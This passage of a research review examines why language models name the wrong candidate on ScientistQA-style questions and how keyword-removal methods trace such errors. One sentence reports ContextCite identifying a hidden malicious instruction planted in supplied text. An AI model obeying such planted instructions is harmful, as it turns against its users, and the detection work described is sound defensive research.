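| GPT-5.2 | Low | 11.8 | 85.5 | 7.9 | 57.6 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | High | 10.3 | 87.0 | 6.2 | 53.0 | 2.7 |

Error rates ranged from 2.50 per cent for Gemini to 37.23 per cent for DeepSeek without reasoning. Guessing between the two names would give 50 per cent.

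In every setting, the model had answered both probes correctly on at least 36 per cent of the questions it got wrong. This share was highest for Gemini, at about 80 per cent, mainly because Gemini passed both probes on nearly every question. The error rate on questions where a model passed both probes is a better measure of unused knowledge. It was only 2 to 3 per cent for Gemini, but about a third for DeepSeek without reasoning.

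Knowing the facts did help models answer correctly. In every setting, error rates were higher on questions where a model missed at least one probe (19 to 41 per cent) than on questions where it missed none.

A right answer does not prove that a model used the facts either. About 38 per cent of DeepSeek's right answers without reasoning were to questions where it had missed at least one probe. Its stated confidence averaged 84.9 out of 100 for both right and wrong answers. GPT-5.2 with high reasoning judged its own answers somewhat better, averaging 91.1 for right answers and 81.4 for wrong ones.

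### Did the models really know the facts?

The design of the probes offers some protection against guessing on yes-or-no questions. Exactly one of the two scientists fits the deciding fact, so the right answers are always one "yes" and one "no", and a model that gives the same answer to every probe never passes both. Some models did tend to repeat one answer. When Claude with low reasoning got exactly one probe right, it had usually said "no" to both (73 per cent of cases), while DeepSeek without reasoning had usually said "yes" to both (74 per cent).

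This also affects what the last column in the table means. Hu and colleagues conclude that complete ignorance, as measured by the probes, accounts for at most 5.5 per cent of errors. But a model gets both probes wrong only if it reverses the facts, answering that Witten won the prize and Einstein did not. A model that knew nothing and always said "yes" would get one probe right. The low figures therefore show that such reversals were rare, which is much weaker than showing that ignorance was rare. The share of errors with at least one probe wrong is a better first estimate of the role of missing knowledge. It ranges from 20 per cent for Gemini to 64 per cent for Claude, both with high reasoning.

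Because of lucky guesses, the true figure could be even higher. If a model guessed on both probes with a 50% chance of being right on each, it would pass both as often as it failed both. Failing both was rare, so this kind of luck can't explain many passes. A bigger problem is a model that knows one fact and guesses the other. Half of its guesses will be right, and the question will then look like one on which it knew both facts.

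Lucky guesses on the probes could account for most of the cases where GPT-5.2 with high reasoning seemed to know both facts but still answered wrong. It passed both probes on 2,546 questions, and 159 of its main answers to those were wrong. It passed exactly one probe on another 362 questions and got 133 of those wrong. Suppose that on all 362 it knew one fact and guessed wrong on the other, with even odds. It should then have guessed right about as often, so about 362 of the 2,546 passes would be luck. At the same error rate, those lucky passes would include about 133 of the 159 errors, leaving only 26 that a missing fact could not explain.

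This calculation is a worst case, because a model may miss a probe when it firmly believes something false, and such misses don't imply that it passed other probes by luck. For Claude with high reasoning, the calculation predicts 107 errors on questions where the model passed both probes, but there were only 66, so the assumption is clearly too strong there. For Gemini with high reasoning, it accounts for only 18 of 74 such errors. At least some of the errors are therefore hard to attribute to missing facts, but the number is uncertain. Asking each probe several times, as Simhi and colleagues did with their questions, would narrow the range.

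Among questions where a model got exactly one probe right, it made more errors when it had missed the fact that rules out the wrong candidate (in the Einstein question, that Einstein won the prize) than when it had missed the fact about the right candidate. For GPT-5.2 with high reasoning, the error rates were 46 per cent and 32 per cent. All eight settings had a gap in this direction, although it was under 2 percentage points for Claude with high reasoning. The pattern fits the idea that a model leans towards the wrong candidate unless it knows a fact that rules that candidate out.

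### Longer reasoning and supplied profiles

More reasoning cut Claude's error rate from 23.9 to 6.2 per cent and DeepSeek's from 37.2 to 10.6 per cent. Of the other two models, GPT-5.2 improved only slightly, and Gemini made more errors with high reasoning (92) than with low (73), though the difference is small enough to be chance.

Claude improved most on questions where it passed both probes. Its error rate fell from 19.0 to 2.6 per cent on those questions and from 39.7 to 28.9 per cent on the rest. This would be expected if the model already had the facts and longer reasoning helped it recall and compare them. The comparison isn't exact, because Claude also passed more probes with high reasoning, so the questions in each group changed.

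Supplying both scientists' profiles in the prompt almost eliminated the errors. Only DeepSeek without reasoning (99 errors, 3.4 per cent) and Claude with low reasoning (5 errors) still got any questions wrong. The deciding fact had the same wording as before, so a general inability to handle words such as "never" can't explain the original errors. But the result doesn't separate the two main explanations, that the model never learned the facts or that it knew them and failed to use them, because a profile supplies the facts in both cases.

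Supplying the facts made no difference on EUREQA, unlike on ScientistQA, probably because the tasks differ. With a ScientistQA profile, the model only has to check two short lists for one item, while a five-step EUREQA question still requires a series of choices among many candidates.

Faulty answer keys could also produce part of this pattern. If a profile omitted an award that a scientist had won, a model that knew about the award would give the "wrong" answer from memory and the "right" one after reading the profile. The screening compared the questions with the profiles, so it might not catch such omissions. The probes provide some protection, because the model would normally give the "wrong" answer to a probe as well. Such omissions should therefore mostly affect questions where a model appears to have missed a probe.

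The models often failed on the same questions, and all eight settings got the same 10 wrong. If the errors were independent, even one such question would be very unlikely at these error rates. Hu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the models share a shortcut. Several of the 10 questions depend on where a scientist studied or which awards they won, and one asks the model to choose between the chemists Jennifer Doudna and Frances Arnold. Shared gaps in knowledge or faulty questions could also explain these errors.

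Hu and colleagues also wrote 1,500 questions of the same kind about athletes, musicians and buildings. GPT-5.2 correctly answered 92.8 per cent of the questions about athletes, 90.4 per cent of those about musicians and 82.6 per cent of those about buildings, so the difficulty is not limited to questions about scientists.

### Why fame is not the explanation

Models erred less often when the wrong candidate was the more famous of the two. The wrong candidate was more famous in 61.3 per cent of all the questions but in only 45 to 57 per cent of the errors, depending on the setting.

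Questions were also easier when at least one candidate scientist was in the top 1 per cent for fame. GPT-5.2 with high reasoning had an error rate of 5.1 per cent on these questions and 10.9 per cent on the rest. For DeepSeek without reasoning, the rates were 27.8 and 38.4 per cent.

These results rule out fame as a simple explanation, but they could still mask a weaker bias towards famous names. Fame may make a model more likely to choose the wrong candidate, but also more likely to recall the fact that rules that candidate out. Since that fact matters more than the one about the right candidate, the second effect could easily be larger. Most models can recall that Einstein won a Nobel Prize, so his fame may help them reject him. A better test of the bias would compare famous and obscure wrong candidates only on questions where the model passed both probes.

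Hu and colleagues instead blame associations between scientists and particular attributes. In the Einstein question, the words "Nobel Prize in Physics" might steer the model towards Einstein even though "never received" comes just before them. An obscure scientist can still be strongly associated with one institute, which would explain why overall fame is a poor guide.

Testing this explanation would require counting how often each scientist appears with the relevant award or institution in the training text, which isn't public for any of the four models. The researchers acknowledge that they can't identify a frequency imbalance as the sole cause of any error. The shortcut-dominance theorem may therefore explain the ScientistQA results, but the results don't confirm it.

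### Everyday choices and the car wash

Some questions that trigger these shortcuts need no specialist knowledge. A question about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away spread on social media in February 2026, and all four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) describes this as salience bias, meaning that the stated distance outweighs the unstated need to have the car there. One answer reproduced in the paper still recommends walking after describing the question as "trickier than it sounds".

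Hu and colleagues wrote 500 questions of this kind. They took common word associations from a large survey and used GPT to turn them into short scenarios with two options, one tempting and one correct. In one scenario, a tester is waiting at a pad to check a trailer's brake battery, and the question is whether to tow the trailer there or walk over without it. DeepSeek without reasoning got 36.4 per cent of the questions wrong, Claude 16.2, GPT-5.2 8.8 and Gemini 3.6. Each scenario contains the deciding information, so a missing obscure fact is unlikely to explain the errors. But a survey of human associations does not measure what was common in a model's training text.

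In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined the car-wash error more closely. They varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and measured the log-probability of "walk" minus that of "drive" in seven open models. For comparison, they did the same with a trip to a coffee shop, where nobody needs to bring a car.

In every model, the preference for walking fell with distance in much the same way for both trips. The need for the car lowered it by a roughly constant amount, between 2.0 and 10.1 depending on the model. This matches the latent-key model of Tong and colleagues, in which each separate clue adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, and is evidence against the assumption that the prompt has no effect on the balance. At short distances, however, the need for the car was usually too weak to outweigh the preference for walking. Six of the seven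 models recommended driving only once the car wash was somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres away.

The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, recommended driving at every distance, but its answers still followed the same curve. It had only a weak preference for walking, even to a coffee shop 10 metres away, so the need for the car was enough to change its recommendation to driving.

A right answer to a trick question may therefore come from a general preference for the cautious option. To detect this, Li, Zhang and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of questions in which changing one fact, such as a couch to a lamp, removed the hidden constraint and reversed the right answer. Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly every time the constraint applied, but also chose the cautious option 18 per cent of the time when the constraint was absent. Across ten models, this error rate ranged from 12 to 39 per cent, compared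 with 10 per cent for people. An everyday-choice test without such pairs, like the one with 500 questions, can't show whether a right answer came from recognising the constraint or from preferring caution.

### Gemini's role and newer models

Gemini made the fewest errors on the ScientistQA questions, but it also wrote them, so Hu and colleagues warn that comparing it with the other models may be unfair. Writing the questions may not fully explain its lead, because Gemini also did best on the everyday choices, which GPT wrote and Claude proofread. Every model made some errors after passing both probes, so the main result doesn't depend on the ranking.

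The models in the study now have successors, including GPT-6.2, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 newer models on 544 questions that most people find easy, more than half of which include images. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 97.8 per cent correctly on a single try.

In 8 per cent of the wrong answers, the model either solved the familiar version of a puzzle whose details had changed or accepted a false premise. This is the same general type of error as choosing Einstein because the description sounds like him. Such errors were rare, occurring in roughly 440 of nearly 59,000 responses. Most wrong answers, 73 per cent, came from misreading an image. These figures are approximate because another language model judged the cause of each error from one sample response per question and model.

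People made similar mistakes. One candidate question for the exam asked about an event that never happened, and three of the four people who answered it named a real treaty.

Longer reasoning had as uneven an effect as in ScientistQA. Kelly and colleagues grouped the questions into sets of four close variants and estimated how often a model would get all four right on four tries each. Claude Sonnet 5.5's rate rose from 35.3 per cent with low reasoning to 67.6 per cent with the maximum. The rate for Neon, a version of Gemini 4, was 86.8 per cent with low reasoning and 85.8 per cent with its highest setting.

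The researchers kept a question only if at least one older model had failed it, so the error rates overstate how often models fail on ordinary questions. The exam is good evidence that newer models still sometimes answer the familiar question instead of the one they were asked. But because it had no separate probes for the deciding facts, it doesn't show how often models would choose the wrong scientist after passing both probes.

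## Removing one keyword and measuring the change

To find which words in a question lead a model to the wrong name, researchers remove one phrase at a time and measure how much the model's preference between the correct and wrong names changes. Separate questions about the deciding facts can show that the model could recall what it needed to answer correctly, but not which words misled it.

In *PARADISE*, Uzunoğlu, Safa and Şahin (2024) asked models which of four warnings or tips belonged to a goal, such as removing ink stains from fabric. They deleted the keywords that the options shared with the goal, about two tokens per option. Accuracy fell by 15 to 20 per cent for small models trained on the task and by 5 to 15 per cent for large general ones, so the models partly relied on matching words. But a fall in accuracy over a whole test doesn't show which word led to any single answer.

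### The procedure

Tong and colleagues measure the effect of a single phrase in six steps:

1. They record the model's original answer and mark it as right or wrong.
2. They choose the phrases to test by comparing the question with the two scientists' profiles, without looking at any effects.
3. They score both names with the full question and calculate the wrong-minus-right margin.
4. They neutralise one phrase, which means replacing its embeddings with the average of all the model's input embeddings. Every other token stays the same and keeps its position.
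5. They score both names again.
6. They subtract the new margin from the original one.

For a question x and a phrase s, the effect is

$$u_s = m(x) - m(x\setminus s),$$

where x∖s is the question with s neutralised.

Tong and colleagues fixed their rules for matching phrases before measuring anything, because measuring every phrase and keeping the most influential ones would produce large effects even if the differences were only noise. A phrase could be one to eight words long and had to match an attribute in one of the profiles, such as an award or a university. For a named attribute, it had to cover at least 80 per cent of the profile's wording, including at least one distinctive word.

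### Reading the sign

In the earlier worked example, a positive margin means that the model favours Clapton. Under the example's invented odds, the record label favoured Clapton and the remark about the All-Stars favoured Stewart.

| Phrase removed | Margin before | Margin after | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record label | +0.31 | −0.49 | +0.8 |
| Remark about the All-Stars | +0.31 | +1.01 | −0.7 |

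A positive effect means the phrase pushed the model toward the wrong answer, and a negative effect means it pushed the model toward the right one. The two effects are almost the same size, so someone who ignored their signs would see two influential phrases but couldn't tell that one caused the error while the other pushed against it.

Tong and colleagues give two examples from real questions. In one, the model chose Peter Higgs when the right answer was Stephen Hawking. Removing "received an honorary doctorate" moved the margin from +0.67 to −0.33, an effect of +1.00, and made Hawking the likelier answer. In the other, the model correctly chose Shinya Yamanaka. Removing "and the Canada Gairdner", a reference to a medical award, moved the margin from −1.63 to −0.01, a larger effect (−1.62) that left the two names almost tied.

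### What each kind of removal disturbs

Researchers can remove a phrase in several ways, and each one changes something besides the association.

Deleting the phrase shortens the question, moves every later token to an earlier position, and may leave the remaining text ungrammatical. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) gives the example of "This movie is great", which becomes "This movie great" without its verb. Deletion can also change the logic. Without the word "not", the correct answer to the Clapton question would be someone who was associated with the All-Stars.

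Neutralisation keeps the length and positions the same. But the average of all embeddings is not the embedding of any word, so the model receives an input that did not occur in its training. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) warns that average values can add artificial information, as a uniform grey patch would in a photograph, and uses a special mask token instead.

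Replacing a keyword with ordinary words can keep the sentence natural, but the new words bring their own associations. Replacing Warner Bros. with another record label, for example, might also push the answer towards one of the musicians. Using a language model to choose the new words adds that model's biases as well. Sun and colleagues give the example of BERT, an older model for filling gaps in text, which may always complete "ap" with "ple".

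Mask tokens have problems too. *ICE* (2026), a method for testing explanations of model behaviour, compared several kinds of removal on 100 examples with GPT-2, an early text-generating model. Explanations based on attention had a win rate of 59.8 per cent with deletion, but only about 13 per cent when an unknown-word or padding token replaced the removed text. *ICE* attributes the low scores to the model's degenerate outputs. The removal method can therefore change the verdict on the same explanation.

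*Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) leaves the phrase in place but blocks the model's attention to it, which avoids shifting any tokens or retokenizing the text.

Results depend on the method, so *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) recommends comparing explanations only under identical changes to the input. Tong and colleagues treat agreement between methods as evidence that a result is robust, but their single-keyword results on ScientistQA come only from neutralisation.

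### The problem of unfamiliar inputs

All these methods can produce questions unlike anything in the training text, and a model's response to such a question may reveal little about how it handles a normal one. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) describes a systematic skew this can cause, in which a model misclassifies an altered input even though the relevant features remain.

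Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) make the objection more precise in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They accept that if a model's confidence falls after a word is removed, the removal caused the fall. But they worry that people expect the size of the fall to reflect what the model learned about the word, when it may partly reflect chance factors such as the random values training started from.

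In one example, BERT is trained to judge whether single words are positive or negative. To test a word's importance, a researcher replaces it with a mask token, which leaves the model only that token to judge. The word's measured importance then depends on a judgement that can't come from the training examples, because the mask token did not appear in them.

Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing tokens on BERT and a related model, RoBERTa. Every method removed the same randomly chosen 20, 50 or 80 per cent of tokens, so any difference in accuracy had to come from the method. Blocking attention and using mask tokens reduced accuracy the least. On one sentiment test, replacing embeddings with zeros lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.45 percentage points more than using mask tokens did, and deleting tokens lowered RoBERTa's by up to 4.72 points more than blocking attention did.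 The comparison did not include average embeddings.

To fix this, they included altered inputs in the training, so that such inputs would no longer be unfamiliar to the model. This raised accuracy on altered inputs by up to 22.9 points and lowered accuracy on normal ones by an average of 0.7 points. It also changed the apparent importance of words. In a test with yes-or-no questions, removing the most influential words found by a random search lowered confidence by 55.8 points in ordinary models, but by only 31.6 points in the retrained ones.

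This is strong evidence that unfamiliar inputs can distort measurements of importance. The distortion may be smaller on ScientistQA, where Tong and colleagues neutralise only one short phrase at a time. But the remedy is hard to apply there because further training could change the associations they want to measure.

Comparing two names gives some protection against disturbance from neutralisation, because the margin stays the same if both names' scores fall by the same amount. But the margin changes if the disturbance favours one name, for example because the model defaults to the name it generally gives a higher probability.

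### Matched controls

Tong and colleagues address the objection with controls. For every keyword, they also neutralised another stretch of the same question that had as many tokens as the keyword and, where possible, came from the same quarter of the question. These stretches could not overlap any keyword or the eight tokens on either side of it, or contain the candidates' names, details from the profiles, instructions, or words such as "never" and "awarded".

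A fixed rule determined each control phrase, regardless of the phrase's effect on the model. If neutralising any phrase of that length and position were enough to shift the model's preference towards one candidate, the controls should have shifted it too.

### Results on ScientistQA

The test covered 2,204 keywords in the 1,066 probe-known questions from the keyword-mention test, with answers from the same model. Keywords had an average effect of .453 for wrong answers and .500 for correct ones, compared with .037 and about zero for controls. An effect of .453 changes the ratio between the two names' typical per-token probabilities by a factor of about 1.6.

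| Type of keyword | Wrong answers: questions | Wrong answers: keyword | Wrong answers: control | Correct answers: questions | Correct answers: keyword | Correct answers: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 454 | .453 | .037 | 612 | .500 | .000 |
| Award | 324 | .427 | .006 | 374 | .438 | .050 |
| Education | 144 | .648 | .076 | 221 | .723 | .105 |
| Field | 192 | .139 | .048 | 263 | .225 | .032 |
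| Occupation | 79 | .104 | .066 | 148 | .215 | .001 |
| Position held | 63 | .556 | .136 | 96 | .636 | .001 |

A question can contain several types of keyword, so the separate rows add up to more than the total.

The results were weak for fields and occupations, especially in the wrongly answered questions. For occupations, the control effect was more than half the keyword effect. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the keyword effect was −.026 to .224, and Tong and colleagues do not treat the result as conclusive. The interval for fields, .065 to .217, excludes zero, but the keyword effect of .139 is almost the same as the control effect for positions held. A likely reason, as in the keyword-mention test, is that words for fields and occupations often fit both scientists.

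To get each of these figures, Tong and colleagues averaged the signed effects within each question, then within groups of questions about the same person, then across the groups, and finally took the absolute value. In the Clapton example, effects of +0.8 and −0.7 would average to 0.05, so a question with two phrases that each have a large effect would contribute almost nothing. The average size of a keyword's effect must therefore be at least as large as the figures in the table and could be much larger.

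The average for the controls can also be near zero even when individual questions shift a lot, because large shifts in opposite directions cancel out. A near-zero average is therefore good evidence that neutralising unrelated words did not consistently favour the right or the wrong answer, but weaker evidence that any single measurement is reliable.

Dropping the sign also hides whether the keywords mostly helped the right or the wrong answer. This is a serious gap because some of the keywords probably came from the diagnostic evidence. ScientistQA questions end with that evidence, and so many had keywords near the end that Tong and colleagues had to relax their rule for placing controls.

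In the Einstein question, if the name of the Nobel Prize draws the model towards Einstein despite the "never", neutralising the name should make the model more likely to answer Witten, which is correct. If the model uses the whole clause correctly, neutralising the name should make it less likely to answer Witten. Both would count as large effects, but only the first would be evidence of a shortcut.

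### Why a large effect does not mark an error

The keyword effect was slightly larger for correct answers than for wrong ones in every row of the table. Flagging answers with a large effect would therefore not help detect errors here, and might even flag correct answers more often than wrong ones.

A correct answer should depend on something in the question. The model that chose Yamanaka relied on the reference to the award, and it would be more worrying if removing that reference had made no difference. Similarly, in the keyword-mention test, keywords were strongly tied to one scientist whether or not the model answered correctly.

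Keeping the sign doesn't fully solve the problem for a detector, because it doesn't know the right answer. It can measure whether a phrase supports the model's answer, but both misleading and decisive phrases can support it.

### From scores to written answers

A change in the margin doesn't always change the name the model writes, so Tong and colleagues ran a separate test on 91 questions that the model had originally answered wrongly. Each question contained one keyword that clearly favoured the wrong answer and another that clearly favoured the right one. The model answered each question ten times with some randomness, so it sometimes gave the right name even with the full question.

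| Phrase neutralised | Right name (%) | Wrong name (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.9 | 60.9 |
| Keyword favouring the wrong answer | 52.4 | 44.7 |
| Matched control for that keyword | 38.0 | 60.1 |
| Keyword favouring the right answer | 15.4 | 83.5 |
| Matched control for that keyword | 32.5 | 65.9 |

Neutralising the keyword that favoured the wrong answer raised the share of correct names by 14.5 percentage points (confidence interval 11.0 to 18.1), while its control made almost no difference. Neutralising the keyword that favoured the correct answer lowered the share by 22.5 points, compared with 5.4 points for its control.

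This is better evidence than the averaged scores, because the signs of the two effects correctly predicted which way the written answers would move. It also shows that neutralising unrelated words can do some harm. When Tong and colleagues neutralised two unrelated stretches of text at once, the share of correct names fell to 27.7 per cent.

The improvement probably wouldn't be as large for errors in general, because Tong and colleagues selected questions with strong effects in both directions. For each question, they used the pair of keywords whose weaker effect was largest. Even in these favourable cases, the model still gave the wrong name 44.7 per cent of the time after they neutralised the misleading keyword.

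### Tracing an error across many prompts

A phrase that affects the answer to one question may have no effect in another. Sun and colleagues look for prompt fragments that produce the same error in many contexts. Their tracing algorithm starts with a known false output, such as "Elton John" in the earlier example.

It then creates 512 variations of the prompt by replacing random tokens with others that have similar embeddings. For example, "born" might become "died" or "married". Sun and colleagues use this method because it gives more varied text than masking tokens or having BERT fill the gaps.

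The algorithm next measures how strongly each token is associated with the false output across these variations. It keeps the 20 strongest, tries adding each other token from the prompt to them, and keeps the 20 strongest combinations. It repeats this until the combinations reach a set length or stop improving.

To test the results, Sun and colleagues kept half the tokens in each prompt, replaced the rest in four ways, including with random tokens and with text written by another model, and measured how often the original error returned. For each model, the table compares the tracing algorithm with the best of the standard methods, which score the importance of individual tokens. The figures are averages over seven kinds of prompt, including requests for biographies, code and scholarly references.

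| Model | Tracing algorithm (%) | Best standard method (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 46.5 | 19.8 |
| OLMo-7B | 42.5 | 27.5 |

In one example, GPT-4o was given the web address of a research paper and asked for a summary. It described a different, much better-known paper, which introduced a training method called Adam. The fragment the algorithm found was mostly pieces of the address. GPT-4o still named the Adam paper when those pieces appeared among random characters, or after a sentence about a cat jumping over the moon.

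The comparison with standard methods somewhat favours the tracing algorithm because it searches for fragments that bring back an error in new contexts, which is what the test measures. The other methods are designed to explain a single prompt. However, the test filled the gaps differently from the search, so the algorithm could not succeed just by fitting the variations used in its search.

For the Clapton question, tracing could show whether the label also leads the model to Clapton in other contexts, which would be good evidence of a stable association. It would not show whether the label outweighed the remark about the All-Stars in this question, which neutralisation measures more directly.

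### Tracing an answer to supplied text

Language models often answer from documents in the prompt. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to find which parts of those documents led to a particular statement in the answer.

They divide the supplied text into sources, usually sentences, and delete random sets of them. For each version, they measure the probability that the model would produce the original response. They then fit a simple formula to the results:

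$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}\approx b+\sum_i w_i v_i.$$

Here p is the probability of the response, v<sub>i</sub> is 1 if source i is present and 0 otherwise, and b is a constant. The weight w<sub>i</sub> is the source's score, and a high score means the source made the response more likely. The fitting method sets most weights to zero because a statement usually depends on only a few sources.

Removing each sentence separately would require one model run per sentence, but *ContextCite* can use far fewer. For a response about the weather in Antarctica, 32 altered versions were enough to analyse a text of 98 sentences. Two sentences accounted for most of the response, and the effect of deleting both was about the sum of their separate effects.

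Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested *ContextCite* on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, using two question-answering tasks and one summarisation task. With only 32 altered versions of the supplied text, it matched or outperformed methods based on attention, gradients and similarity of meaning. When the text contained a hidden malicious instruction, *ContextCite* gave that instruction the highest score more than 95 per cent of the time.

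Llama-3-8B also checked its own answers more accurately when given only the highest-scoring sources than when given the full text.

A high score means that a source caused the statement, not that it supports the statement. If a model gives a false answer because it misread a sentence, *ContextCite* should identify that sentence. Keyword removal can likewise identify a misleading phrase as easily as a helpful one.

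*ContextCite* keeps the question fixed and varies only the supplied text, so it would not normally test a keyword in a closed-book question. If a model answered from its training, no part of the supplied text should receive a high score. The method measures the probability of one response, whereas a margin measures whether a phrase favours that response over a particular rival.

### Using removal to change the answer

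*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* uses keyword removal to correct errors while the model is answering. Its method, CoDA, looks for words the model has neglected and gives them more influence on the answer.

In one example, the prompt is a request for a famous African researcher in machine learning, and the model's output is Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian. CoDA masks one token of the prompt at a time and compares the probabilities for the next token of the answer with and without the mask. If Bengio is about as likely with "African" masked as without the mask, the model may have given that word too little weight.

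CoDA considers only tokens with at least 1 per cent of the probability of the most likely one. It combines the comparisons into a score for each masked token, with an extra term for answers that are plausible only with the full prompt. The paper's explanation of this score is confusing, because it says that the extra term shows the model escaping from overshadowing, but also that a high total indicates overshadowing.

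After finding a neglected word, CoDA gives most possible next tokens y the score

$$\log p(y\mid X)-\log p(y\mid X'),$$

where X is the full prompt and X′ is the prompt with the word masked. It then chooses the token with the highest score, which favours answers that the masked word made more likely. A slightly different rule covers tokens that were plausible only with the full prompt.

The invented odds for the Clapton question can illustrate this, assuming that a mask covers the whole remark and each name is a single token. With the full question, Clapton has a probability of 65 per cent and Stewart 35 per cent. Without the remark, the probabilities are 88 and 12 per cent. Clapton's score is log(0.65/0.88) = −0.30 and Stewart's is log(0.35/0.12) = +1.07, so CoDA would choose Stewart.

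The result depends on masking the right words. If the record label is masked, Clapton has a probability of 27 per cent and Stewart 73 per cent. The scores would then be +0.88 for Clapton and −0.74 for Stewart, so CoDA would further favour Clapton, the wrong answer.

The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers from Llama-2-7B-chat. The comparison column gives the highest score among four other methods, such as asking the model to reason step by step or to revise its answer.

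| Task | Ordinary decoding | Best other method | CoDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| End a well-known proverb with an unusual word | 28.8 | 34.7 | 41.9 |
| Answer from a passage with a changed name | 8.5 | 19.2 | 26.8 |
| Give the date of an invented event | 41.4 | 53.6 | 65.0 |

The gains were similar for a Mistral model. On standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, Llama scored about the same as with ordinary decoding. How the words to mask were chosen made little difference. On the passages with changed names, four word-selection programs gave scores between 25.4 and 29.1 per cent, compared with 26.8 per cent from trying each token in turn.

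These results show that contrasting a prompt with a masked version can make a model follow details it would otherwise neglect. In the proverb and passage tasks, though, the prompt supplied the correct answer or specified how it should end. In a ScientistQA question, the model must first recall whether a scientist won a prize before it can make use of the word "never", and the paper did not test CoDA on questions of that kind.

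## How several keywords in one query interact

The effect of neutralising one keyword can depend on what else is in the question. When phrases repeat, complete or reverse one another, the effect of removing two together differs from the sum of their separate effects. The worked odds for the Clapton question don't include this interaction because they were calculated as if the label and the remark acted independently.

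### Why effects need not add up

If two phrases give the same clue, removing either one may change little because the other remains. Cheng, Geuter and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Jevidence* when they deleted passages from documents. Their models chose from a list of answers, and human annotators had marked the passages relevant to each of 3,279 questions. The researchers ranked passages by how much deleting each one lowered the probability of the model's answer.

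When deleting a single marked passage lowered that probability by at least 5 percentage points, the ranking put a marked passage first nearly as often as an attention-based method. On the other questions, it did so 20 to 42 points less often. These included questions where deleting all the marked passages had a clear effect but deleting any one of them did not. *Cited but Unused* (2026) reports a similar weakness in tracing claims to retrieved documents. Deleting one passage at a time gave an AUROC of only 0.541 to 0.667 across six models, because a model can often produce the same answer from another passage or from memory.

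Some words have an effect only in combination. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* gives the example "He is a green hand", where "green" and "hand" together mean a beginner. Removing either word eliminates that meaning, so removing both has no further effect on it.

Negation can produce an even larger departure from simple addition. Suppose that in the question about Einstein and Witten, the clause "never received the Nobel Prize in Physics" gives a wrong-minus-right margin of −0.6, which favours Witten. Without "never", the clause would fit Einstein, and the margin might be +0.8. Without the name of the prize, the clause would not help distinguish the two men, whether or not "never" remained, and the margin might be 0. The effect is then −1.4 for "never" and −0.6 for the prize, which add up to −2.0, but neutralising both has an effect of only −0.6.

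Whether keywords appear to interact also depends on the scale of measurement. In the worked odds, removing the label raises Stewart's probability by 38 percentage points, and removing the remark lowers it by 23. These changes sum to a rise of 15 points, but removing both phrases raises the probability by only 5, even though the example treats them as independent. In log-odds, the two effects add exactly. An apparent interaction measured in probabilities may therefore come only from the scale, which is a good reason to use margins.

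Some evidence suggests that the effects of keywords add up inside the network. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, studied how the open model Pythia-2.8B completes prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". Some attention heads use "Colosseum" to raise the scores of Italy and Rome, while others use "country" to raise the scores of many countries, including Italy. Both contributions add to Italy's score. Some of the heads that respond to the subject do so regardless of the question, so a prompt about Michael Jordan's country still raises the score of "basketball".

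The effect of removing several words together may not equal the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. Information about the subject spreads to later words of the prompt, so removing one word can change what another contributes.

In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measured how much interactions between parts of an input matter. They masked random parts of inputs, recorded the models' outputs, and fitted formulas to predict them. Across four tasks, two of which used Llama models to answer questions, formulas that included interactions fitted about 15 to 25 per cent better than formulas that gave each part a fixed weight. This is good independent evidence that interactions matter, but the researchers masked about half of each input at a time, and interactions may matter less when only one or two phrases are missing.

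### Competition, redundancy and synergy

Tong and colleagues write u(S) for the effect of neutralising a set of keywords S together, measured in the same way as for a single phrase. For two keywords i and j, the interaction is

$$I_{ij}=u(\{i,j\})-u(\{i\})-u(\{j\}).$$

Suppose an award has an effect of +0.5, so it supports the wrong scientist, and a university has an effect of −0.4, so it supports the right one. If neutralising both has an effect of +0.2, the interaction is

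$$0.2-0.5-(-0.4)=+0.1.$$

Simple addition would give a joint effect of +0.1, so the interaction accounts for the other +0.1.

Tong and colleagues sort pairs with a threshold of .10.

| Label | Condition |
|---|---|
| Competition | The two separate effects have opposite signs, and both are larger than .10 in size |
| Synergy | Both separate effects are positive, and the interaction is above .10 |
| Redundancy | The interaction is below −.10 |
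| Other | Every remaining pair |

Synergy and redundancy require the interaction to pass the threshold both in the original question and on average when other keywords are missing. The paper doesn't make clear whether redundancy also requires two positive effects.

The award and the university compete, meaning that they favour different answers, and they would do so even if the interaction were zero. Competition therefore doesn't show that either keyword changes the effect of the other. Tong and colleagues present it as evidence that keyword effects are not independent, but that doesn't follow from their definition. The label and the remark in the worked odds also compete, although the example assumes independence.

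The other two labels can mislead because they describe the effects of removing keywords. Butler and colleagues use "synergy" in its ordinary sense, for items worth more together than the sum of their separate values. Measuring removals instead of additions reverses the sign of the interaction. Suppose two words support the wrong answer only in combination, as "green" and "hand" together mean a beginner, and neutralising either word or both has an effect of +0.5. The interaction is 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.5, which Tong and colleagues would call redundancy.

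Suppose two phrases repeat the same misleading clue. Neutralising either one alone has an effect of +0.1, and neutralising both has an effect of +0.6. The interaction is +0.4, which counts as synergy even though the phrases are redundant in the ordinary sense. If the clue favoured the right answer instead, the effects would be negative and the pair could not count as synergistic.

### Averaging over backgrounds

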